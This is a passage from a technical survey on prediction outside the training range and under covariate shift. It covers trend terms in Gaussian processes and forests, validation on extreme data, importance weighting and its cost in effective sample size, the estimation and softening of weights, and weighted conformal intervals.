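| Least-squares line | 13 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The linear mean removes the bias of 12 but brings back the variance of a fitted slope. The reported variance of 58 is much larger than the prediction variance because the model also allows the Gaussian process itself to rise or fall across the five points, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of the slope belongs to the trend.

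*Orthogonal Gaussian process models* (2016) describes the same ambiguity and notes that predictions can be good even when the trend estimate is poor. The Gaussian process makes up for a poor trend within the range of the training data, but nothing does far outside it. A trend known in advance avoids the problem, and *Statistical Emulators for Pricing and Hedging Longevity Risk Products* (2015) suggests using an analytic approximation as a fixed trend and fitting the Gaussian process to the residuals.

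Comparisons of constant and linear means give mixed results. *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes* (2010) cites earlier work in which a linear mean was sufficient, and sometimes necessary, to capture the overall trend of a computer simulation. *A Comprehensive Bayesian Treatment of the Universal Kriging model* (2018) found a clear benefit only when the true trend had the assumed form and stood out from the remaining variation. In *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes* (2013), a linear mean helped slightly with one covariance function and hurt slightly with a smoother one.

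Rodríguez-Arelis and Welch (2023) tested extrapolation more directly in *Data-Adaptive Dimensional Analysis for Accurate Interpolation and Extrapolation in Computer Experiments*. They trained Gaussian processes on a formula for water flow through a borehole, then tested them with four of the eight inputs outside their training ranges. The linear mean did not improve the predictions, and it made little difference in a simulation of a cooling sphere. The test inputs were probably still close enough to the training data for the Gaussian process to continue the trend by itself, which it can do for some distance if the function is very smooth.

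Changing the inputs helped much more. Rodríguez-Arelis and Welch combined them into ratios without physical units. A model trained on triangles a few centimetres across can then handle triangles several kilometres across, because the ratios of their sides are the same. For the sphere, with 560 training runs, this cut the prediction error from about 18% to 2% of the error from always predicting the training average. But another set of unitless inputs gave an error of 56%, so making the inputs unitless is not enough by itself.

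The trend can also have the wrong form. OpenTURNS's software example *Gaussian Process Regression* fits a Gaussian process with a quadratic trend to eight points of the oscillating function $x\sin(x/2)$ between 0 and 10. When the plot is extended to inputs between $-10$ and $20$, the prediction far from the data is just the quadratic, which approximates the function poorly.

### Forests fitted to residuals

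*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) combines a random forest with the lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients and sets some of them to zero. The method fits the lasso first, fits the forest to the lasso's residuals, and adds the two predictions.

One example is corn yield in Iowa, which has risen for decades as seeds and farming methods improved. A random forest averages past yields, so it can never predict a record yield. For 2015, its root-mean-square error was just over 10% higher than a linear regression's, and the combined method improved on the forest.

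In simulations, the combined method beat the forest in all six scenarios, by a wide margin when the test inputs went outside the training range. The lasso was slightly better than the combined method when the true relation was linear. The combined method also did much better than the forest at predicting the strength of concrete outside the training range. However, two of the four concrete tests split the data by strength, the output, which changes $p(y\mid x)$. Only the other two, which split by the ratio of cement to water, are close to covariate shift.

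Zhang and colleagues choose the lasso penalty by cross-validating the combined model. In the concrete example, the chosen penalty averaged 1.0, compared with 0.08 for the lasso alone, so the combined model kept fewer linear terms. Dropping a linear term raises the cross-validation error only slightly, because the forest can reproduce a linear effect within the training range. But only the linear term can continue the effect outside that range.

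Goulet Coulombe (2026) points out another weakness of fitting the linear model first in *LGB+*, which is that the linear model captures as much of the signal as it can before any trees are fitted. His alternative builds the model in many small steps. Each step fits both a small tree and a linear function of one input to the remaining errors, then keeps whichever predicts held-out data better.

He tested the method on US economic data. Between 2007 and 2019, its error in forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead was 33% lower than that of a forecast based on past unemployment alone, and for industrial production it was 12% lower. Most of these gains came from the linear part. After the pandemic, he found the linear part "actively harmful" for several measures of economic activity. Falling production of some materials had usually signalled a recession, but no recession followed when it fell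 after the interest-rate rises of 2022. The linear part still improved forecasts of new housing construction, because construction did slow.

The post-pandemic failures may reflect conditional shift rather than extrapolation. In either case, the linear terms did well while the old relation held, and nothing in their earlier success indicated that the relation would stop holding.

### Feature choice as an assumption about continuation

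Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, make this argument precise for any choice of features, including trend terms. Suppose the true relation is one of two functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is $\epsilon$. They prove that, for at least one of the two, any test based on $n$ training examples picks the right function with probability at most

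$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the flattening example, the two functions agree everywhere in the training range, so $\epsilon = 0$ and the bound is 50%, the same as guessing. If the function flattened at $t = 9.5$ instead, the bound would rise only to about 75%, although the two values at $t = 15$ would be 30 and 19.

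Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. A network that received $x$ had an average error of 156% of the function's average size. The same kind of network had an error of 0.3% when it instead received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, which build in the assumption that the function repeats. Within the training range, both had an error of 0.3%.

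Another experiment tested predictions of the orbital periods of planets around other stars. The models were trained on planets close to their stars and tested on more distant ones. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is linear in the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass. A linear regression on these logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets, compared with 79% for a network trained on the raw inputs. A network trained on the logarithms still had an error of 61%, because it did not continue the linear trend beyond the training data.

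A partly wrong assumption can be better or worse than none. On a function that repeats in several inputs, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.26 outside the training range, compared with 0.01 for the exact frequency and 0.55 for the raw inputs. But giving the correct features for only some of four interacting inputs increased the error from 0.35 to between 0.50 and 0.60. Within the training range, the features with the wrong frequency gave a lower error than the correct ones (0.004 against 0.008), so a good fit there did not identify the right assumption.

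### Trends for extreme inputs

Extreme-value theory, which studies the tails of probability distributions, makes weaker assumptions than a fixed straight line does. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews this work, starting from the fact that any guarantee in a region without data requires extra assumptions. For a single variable, the theory assumes that the tail beyond a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, which has only a scale and a shape parameter. This assumption holds for most common distributions.

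In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) use this result for regression. They convert the input and the output to a common scale by matching percentiles, using the Pareto approximation for the tails. They then fit a straight line for large inputs on that scale and convert its predictions back. If the output is a noiseless increasing function of the input, an input at its 99th percentile always gives an output at its 99th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile, so the relation on the common scale is exactly a straight line, however curved the original function is. With noise, the median output is still close to linear on that scale in many cases.

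Buriticá and Engelke compared their method with an ordinary forest, a forest that fits local straight lines, and engression, a method that assumes an increasing function with noise added to the input. In simulations with two inputs, they changed the mean of one input, the variance of both, or the correlation between them. Their method performed best under all three shifts, and the ordinary forest performed worst. The forest with local lines did better than the ordinary one but could not follow quadratic or cubic curves outside the training data.

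The guarantee covers only the relative error, and in general it holds only up to a limit beyond the data. It also requires that the noise have no heavier a tail than the signal. More importantly for drifting inputs, the extreme-value framework treats distant inputs as rare draws from the training distribution. This assumption suits a record flood better than a future date. In the flattening example, the training distribution ends at $t = 10$, so it could not produce $t = 15$ even as a rare draw.

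Another approach in the review gives a range of possible values instead of a single prediction. It assumes that the function's derivatives outside the data stay within the limits observed inside. In the flattening example, the observed slope is always 2, so applying this assumption to the first derivative gives only the value 30 at $t = 15$, but the true value is 20. If we assume only that the slope stays between 0 and 2, the range is 20 to 30 and includes both continuations.

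### Testing a trend on the latest or most extreme data

Ordinary cross-validation holds out random examples, most of which lie between training examples. To test a trend, we should hold out the latest block of time or the most extreme values of the drifting input. For the rainfall networks, that could mean training on cooler months and validating on the warmest ones.

Aguilar and colleagues compared four options in 300 trials with data from a sine curve: sine and cosine features, two polynomials and the raw input. Validating just beyond the training range selected the sine and cosine features in every trial. Cross-validation selected them in 81% of trials and a polynomial in the rest.

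The held-out block should be about as far from the remaining data as the real test inputs will be. Before predicting 5 units ahead in the flattening example, we could train on $t = 0$ to $5$ and check the predictions near $t = 10$. With a longer record, we can repeat this from several starting points. After choosing a trend, we should refit it to all the data, because the held-out block is the most informative part for extrapolation.

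However, this kind of validation only shows whether the trend continued in the past. If we train on $t = 0$ to $8$ and validate on $t = 8$ to $10$, the line has a mean squared error of about 1.1 and the tree about 8.9. These errors would be the same if the true function flattened at $t = 10$. Choosing the line is reasonable on this evidence, but we need some other reason, such as a physical law or experience with similar series, to expect the trend to continue beyond $t = 10$.

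If we are unsure whether a trend will continue, we can damp it. Suppose we consider the two continuations in the flattening example equally likely. Predicting 30 or 20 gives an expected squared error of 50, while predicting 25 gives 25. A damped trend multiplies the slope by a factor below 1 at each step, so the forecast levels off. With a factor of 0.8 per unit of time, the forecast is 25.4 at $t = 15$ and approaches 28 in the long run. Like ridge regression, damping adds some bias to reduce the risk of a larger error.

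### When the trend overlaps with other inputs

A time trend can be hard to separate from other inputs that also rise over time. Suppose time and temperature, both standardized, have a correlation of 0.95 in 100 training examples. In a linear model, a later point with both inputs 2 standard deviations above their means has a leverage of 0.05. If temperature is instead back at its mean, the leverage is 0.42. It is higher because the prediction now depends on the separate effects of time and temperature, which the data determine much less precisely than their combined effect.

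A penalty hides this problem without solving it. The lasso often keeps only one of two highly correlated inputs, and a different training sample might lead it to keep the other. The two resulting models make similar predictions as long as time and temperature rise together, but their predictions diverge if warming speeds up or stops.

Leaving out the time trend is often better if a measured input explains the change and will be available when the model is in use. For example, a physical relation between rainfall and temperature is more likely to continue than a fixed yearly increase in rainfall. Without such an input, as with the improvements in Iowa's seeds and farming methods, a time trend may be the only practical way to represent the change.

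## What does importance weighting correct, and what does it cost?

A trend term is an assumption about inputs beyond the training data. Often, though, the test inputs lie within the training range but are concentrated where training examples are sparse. The standard correction is then importance weighting, which fits the same model to the same examples but weights each example in proportion to its density ratio $w(x) = p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. This requires test inputs but not their labels.

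### From test error to weighted training error

Let $L(x,y)$ be a model's loss on one example, such as its squared error. Its average on test data is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[L] = \iint L\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy = \iint w(x)\,L\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w L].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by the training density. Kimura and Hino (2024) give the same derivation in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. The derivation assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in training and use, so weighting cannot correct a conditional shift. It also assumes that the training density is positive wherever the test density is. If the training data cover $t = 0$ to $10$ and we want a prediction at $t = 15$, every training example has a weight of zero and there is nothing to fit.

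For a linear model, the method minimizes $\sum_i w(x_i)(y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2$. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $W$, the solution is

$$\hat\beta_w = (X^\top W X)^{-1}X^\top W y.$$

In the earlier example, the training inputs are spread evenly between $-2$ and $2$, and the test inputs lie between 1 and 2. The weights are 4 for training inputs between 1 and 2 and 0 for the rest, so weighted least squares fits the model to only that quarter of the data.

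### What weighting corrects

Suppose the curve is again $f(x) = x + 0.1x^2$, and the test inputs are normal with the same spread as the training inputs but with mean $m$ instead of 0. The ordinary least-squares line still averages $0.1 + x$. In large samples, the weighted line approaches the best straight line for inputs around $m$. For $m = 2$, that line is $-0.3 + 1.4x$, and weighting reduces the squared bias, averaged over the test inputs, from 0.34 to 0.02. The remaining bias comes from curvature that no straight line can fit.

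If we fit a quadratic, the model is well specified, so the weighted and unweighted fits both average to the true function. Weighting then has no bias to remove, but it generally adds variance. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, if the noise variance is constant, ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of all unbiased predictions that are weighted sums of the training outputs.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, whose 2000 paper introduced importance weighting for covariate shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general version. In a well-specified linear model with constant noise, neither weighting to any degree nor averaging fits with different degrees of weighting gives a lower expected test error than the unweighted fit.

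Prediction variance grows away from the training data even in well-specified models, so importance weighting does not fix it and usually makes it worse. But if noise varies with the input and is lower where the test inputs lie, weighting favours the more precise examples and can reduce the variance.

If we know which term the model is missing, adding it is better than weighting. With 10,000 examples and $m = 2$, an unweighted quadratic has no bias and an average prediction variance of about 0.002, while the weighted line's squared bias alone is ten times that variance.

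### The cost in effective examples

If we average $n$ outputs with weights $w_i$, independent noise gives the result a variance of $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ outputs has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}.$$

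The approximation holds in large samples because the density ratio averages 1 over the training distribution. In the example with weights of 4 and 0, the average squared weight is $16 \times \tfrac14 = 4$, so $n_{\text{eff}} = n/4$, which is the number of training examples that fall between 1 and 2.

For a normal input whose mean moves by $m$ standard deviations, the density ratio is $\exp(mx - m^2/2)$. Its average square over the training distribution is $\exp(m^2)$, so

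$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-m^2}.$$

Thus 10,000 training examples are equivalent to about 3,700 examples from the test distribution for $m = 1$, 183 for $m = 2$ and 1 for $m = 3$. At $m = 10$, roughly the distance at which we have been comparing models, matching one example from the test distribution would take about $3\times10^{43}$ training examples.

For a well-specified straight line in large samples, the prediction variance averaged over the test inputs is $\sigma^2(2+m^2)/n$ without weights. Weighting multiplies it by the same factor, $e^{m^2}$, which is about 2.7 for $m = 1$ and 55 for $m = 2$.

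The weights in a single sample often look better than this. With 10,000 examples and $m = 3$, they typically give an effective sample size of about 40, not 1. The largest training input is usually around 3.8, so the sample lacks the examples that would get the most extreme weights. About a fifth of the test inputs are larger than that, and the weighted fit has no data there. A figure calculated from the observed weights can therefore make the overlap look better than it is.

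A change in spread can be even worse than a change in mean. If a normal input keeps its mean but its variance at least doubles, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]$ is infinite. In the two-input example, the variance along the thin direction grew a hundredfold, well past that threshold. Importance weighting is therefore least usable under the kind of shift that most increases the variance of least squares.

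### Estimating the weights

The density ratio is rarely known. Most methods estimate it directly instead of estimating the two densities separately and dividing, because a small error in a tiny training density becomes a large error in the ratio.

A domain classifier can supply the ratio. If $c(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ came from the test set, then by Bayes' rule

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{test}}}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

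If the training and test sets are the same size, an input that the classifier gives a 0.8 probability of coming from the test set gets a weight of 4. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give weights of 99 and 999, so the largest weights depend on small differences in probability that a classifier can hardly estimate.

Kernel mean matching chooses the weights that minimize the maximum mean discrepancy between the weighted training inputs and the test inputs. With a suitable kernel, this discrepancy compares the whole distributions rather than only their means, which many different sets of weights could match.

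Another approach fits a flexible function $\hat w$ to the ratio by least squares. The true ratio is unknown, but the squared error expands to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[(\hat w - w)^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\hat w^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\hat w] + \text{constant},$$

and we can estimate both averages from unlabelled inputs. A related method, KLIEP, maximizes the average logarithm of $\hat w$ over the test inputs while keeping its average over the training inputs at 1.

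In *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026) weight training examples without fitting a density ratio. They match each test input to its nearest training example, and an example's weight is the share of test inputs matched to it, multiplied by the number of training examples $n$. With 100 training examples and 1,000 test inputs, an example matched to 50 test inputs gets a weight of 5. The weights are defined even where the training and test inputs don't overlap, but if every test input lies beyond the training range, a single example at the edge may get all the weight.

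Kimura and Hino note that ratio estimates become much less accurate when the distributions are far apart. One remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets and multiply the ratios between neighbours. A shift of three standard deviations could be split into six steps of half a standard deviation, and the ratio for each step would be much easier to estimate. This improves the estimated weights, but even with perfect weights, the effective sample size would be only about one ten-thousandth of the actual sample size.

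### Softening the weights

Since a few large weights cause most of the variance, a common remedy is to shrink them. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with that limit. Relative weights divide the test density by a mixture of the training and test densities, which also limits their size. A third option raises each weight to a power $a$ between 0 and 1, where $a = 0$ gives ordinary least squares and $a = 1$ gives full weighting.

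When the input is normal and its mean shifts by $m$, weighting by $w^a$ is the same as weighting for a shift of $am$. The effective sample size rises to $n\,e^{-a^2m^2}$, and the line fits the curve best between the training and test means. The table shows the result for a line fitted to the bent curve, with $m = 2$ and 10,000 examples. The variances are large-sample approximations from a formula by Zhang and colleagues and include the effect of drawing new inputs.

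| Power $a$ | Effective sample size | Squared bias | Prediction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.001 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 3,679 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 183 | 0.02 | 0.057 | 0.08 |

Half weighting removes most of the bias and adds very little variance. With a smaller shift of $m = 1$, full weighting reduces the squared bias only from 0.07 to 0.02, and its extra variance cancels this gain if there are only about 100 examples.

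The best power depends on the unknown curvature, so we have to choose the power from data. Ordinary cross-validation measures error on the training distribution. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies the error on each held-out example by that example's density ratio, which makes the estimate almost unbiased for the test distribution. In experiments that Kimura and Hino cite, however, estimates of the weighted error were consistently too low. Skewed weights could explain this. Most samples contain no example with a very large weight, so their estimates are too low, and the few samples that do contain one give estimates high enough to offset this in the average.

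Zhang and colleagues fit the model with each power $a = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$ and combine the eleven sets of coefficients instead of choosing one. They choose the mixture that minimizes the squared distance from the fully weighted fit over the test inputs, plus a penalty for variance. The fully weighted fit is the reference because it has almost no bias relative to the best linear model for the test distribution. Without the penalty, the method would always choose the reference itself, which is noisy.

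They prove that if the model is misspecified, the method's error approaches that of the best possible mixture as the sample sizes grow. They also prove that if the model is well specified and the penalty grows with the sample size, the mixture concentrates on powers near zero, which leaves the data almost unweighted. Both results assume a bounded density ratio, so they do not apply to the shifted normal input above.

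Their main simulation has six inputs and a linear model that omits two cubic terms and an interaction. The inputs have a standard deviation of 1.5 in training and 1 in testing, which keeps the density ratio bounded. The means of two inputs shift by 1.2 or 1.5. With the larger shift, weighting reduces 50 to 200 training examples to an effective sample size of about 5 to 18. Ordinary least squares did well when the data were scarce and noisy, and stronger weighting did better as the noise fell. The averaging method stayed competitive throughout.

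They also predicted U.S. birth weights, training on records from 2016 and testing on records from 2024. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each trial, averaged over 1,000 trials, in thousandths of a squared kilogram.

| Training examples | Averaging | Power chosen by weighted cross-validation | No weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
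| 50 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Averaging was best at every sample size, but the differences were tiny compared with the variance of birth weight, roughly 300 in these units. Full weighting was worse than no weighting throughout, and clipping the top tenth of the weights barely helped.

### Ratios without an upper limit

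Most theory assumes that the density ratio is bounded, or unbounded but known exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, drop both assumptions. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the test density with a mixture of the two densities. For an equal mixture it is

$$\phi = \frac{2w}{1+w},$$

which never exceeds 2 and is therefore easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate just below its maximum and convert it back with $w = \phi/(2-\phi)$.

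The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors near the maximum. A relative ratio of 1.98 converts to a weight of 99, but 1.97 converts to 66 and 1.99 to 199. The cap can rise as the unlabelled samples get larger. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting regression converges at a near-optimal rate if there are enough unlabelled inputs and the density ratio has a finite moment of some order above two.

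The effective sample size can stay large even when the ratio is unbounded. In one of their examples, the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the ratio is $-\log x$, which goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 0. The average squared ratio is 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual one. By contrast, an input whose variance doubles from training to test fails their moment condition, because even the ratio's second moment is infinite.

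### Weighting only what matters

When the inputs are independent, each input's shift reduces the effective sample size by some factor, and these factors multiply. If 20 inputs each move by half a standard deviation, the sum of the squared shifts is 5, and 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of $10{,}000\,e^{-5}$, or about 67. If only two of the inputs affect the output, we can weight for the shift in those two alone, and the effective sample size is about 6,100.

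Jiao and colleagues extend this idea to features that a neural network learns. Their method learns a small set of features that retain the information about the output, estimates the density ratio of these features with a domain classifier, and then fits a weighted predictor. Each new weight is the average of the original weights over all training inputs with the same features, and this averaging removes variation unrelated to the output.

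They also prove upper bounds on the error. For $p$ inputs, $d$ learned features and a function of smoothness $\beta$, the bound shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ instead of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With $\beta = 2$, $p = 20$ and $d = 2$, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data instead of about 4,000 times. In experiments on six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy among four variants that included or omitted its parts.

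The bounds assume that the features keep all the information relevant to the output. If the features lose some of it, the method can turn a covariate shift into a conditional shift. Features learned only from training labels are most likely to miss information that matters mainly for the test inputs.

In *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares*, Lin, Shi and Wang (2026) weight the examples before reducing the inputs. Partial least squares compresses correlated inputs into a few components chosen for their relation to the output, and the shift can change which components are best. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 800 labelled examples, the weighted version predicted better than the ordinary one, by a margin that grew with the shift. The true relation included a quadratic term that the linear model lacked, so there was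 bias to correct. The comparison also used the true density ratios as weights, which would be hard to estimate for 1,000 inputs.

### Why weights fade in neural networks

Importance weights control the trade-off between examples when a model can't fit them all well. A straight line can't fit every part of a curve, so the weights determine where it fits well. An overparameterised model can often fit every training example exactly, which removes the trade-off. If every training error is zero, the weighted sum of squared errors is zero for any choice of weights.

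Classifiers are slightly different, because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero and training can continue indefinitely. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with weight ratios between the classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that the networks classified as dogs.

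On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly unfair because each differently weighted model was a majority vote of nine networks, which varies less than a single network's prediction. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

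Byrd and Lipton used one weight per class, as in a correction for label shift, so they did not directly test density ratios of the inputs. But the explanation doesn't depend on how the weights arise. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that if a linear classifier can separate the training classes, gradient descent approaches the same boundary for any bounded positive weights. This boundary has the largest margin, meaning that it stays as far as possible from the nearest examples, so it depends only on where the examples are.

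The weights do affect how quickly training gets there. The remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. If training stops early, the weights can therefore still have a clear effect on the network. If the classes overlap and the model cannot separate them, the weights also change the final boundary.

Xu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on a network's test error. One of its terms is proportional to $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]/n}$, which is $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. A smaller effective sample size therefore gives a looser bound, even for networks on which the importance weights have little lasting effect.

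Regularization can restore some of the influence of importance weights. Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalization and a penalty on squared parameters each did this, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They object that the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty, which we usually choose for other reasons.

For kernel ridge regression, a formula in Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*, shows how the penalty and the weights interact. With kernel matrix $K$, kernel values $k_0$ between $x_0$ and the training inputs, and penalty $\lambda$, the prediction is

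$$\hat f(x_0) = k_0^\top\big(K + \lambda n W^{-1}\big)^{-1}y.$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the weights have no effect. Otherwise, example $i$ has its own penalty, $\lambda n/w_i$. In a Gaussian process, giving an example a weight of 4 would have the same effect as dividing its assumed noise variance by 4. Chen and colleagues show that weighting can reduce the variance, and that the bias can still vanish if the penalty is suitable. They also cite work in which kernel ridge regression still needed the correction because the model was misspecified.

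### Wider intervals from the same weights

Importance weights can also adjust the intervals around a model's predictions without changing the predictions themselves. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed this in *Conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2019).

Ordinary conformal prediction sets aside $n$ labelled calibration examples and calculates the model's absolute error on each, $R_i = |y_i - \hat f(x_i)|$. For 90% intervals, it takes roughly the 90th percentile of these errors and extends the interval by that amount on either side of each new prediction. If calibration and test examples come from the same distribution, the interval contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

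Covariate shift breaks this guarantee. Suppose we approximate the bent curve with the line $0.1 + x$, and the noise is normal with variance 1. On the training distribution, the 90% intervals extend about 1.7 on each side of the line. After the shift, intervals of the same width cover only 85% of outcomes for $m = 2$ and 73% for $m = 3$.

The weighted version gives each calibration error a share of the total weight:

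$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x_0)}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{w(x_0)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x_0)}.$$

The share $p_0$ belongs to the new input. That input's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The half-width of the interval is the smallest value for which the calibration errors no larger than it have a total share of at least 90%. Errors from examples that resemble the test inputs count for more, which widens the intervals if the model does worse on those examples. For $m = 2$, the half-width rises to at least 1.9.

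With the true density ratio, the guarantee of at least 90% coverage holds again, even if the model is misspecified. The guarantee is for average coverage over test inputs, so coverage can be below 90% for some of them. With an estimated ratio, the guarantee applies to the distribution that the estimated weights imply. If the weights don't depend on the calibration data, coverage on the real test distribution can fall below 90% by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under them.

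Poor overlap produces infinitely wide intervals. If $p_0$ is more than 10%, the calibration errors' shares total less than 90%, so the interval has to include every possible outcome. With 1,000 calibration examples, this happens for almost no test inputs when $m = 1$, about a tenth when $m = 2$ and about half when $m = 3$. Infinite intervals always contain the true outcome, so if half of the intervals are infinite, the others need to cover only 80% of outcomes for overall coverage to reach 90%.

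Clipping the weights can make every interval finite, but it weakens the coverage guarantee. For $m = 2$ and 1,000 calibration examples, clipping at 20 makes every interval finite and lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to about 74%.
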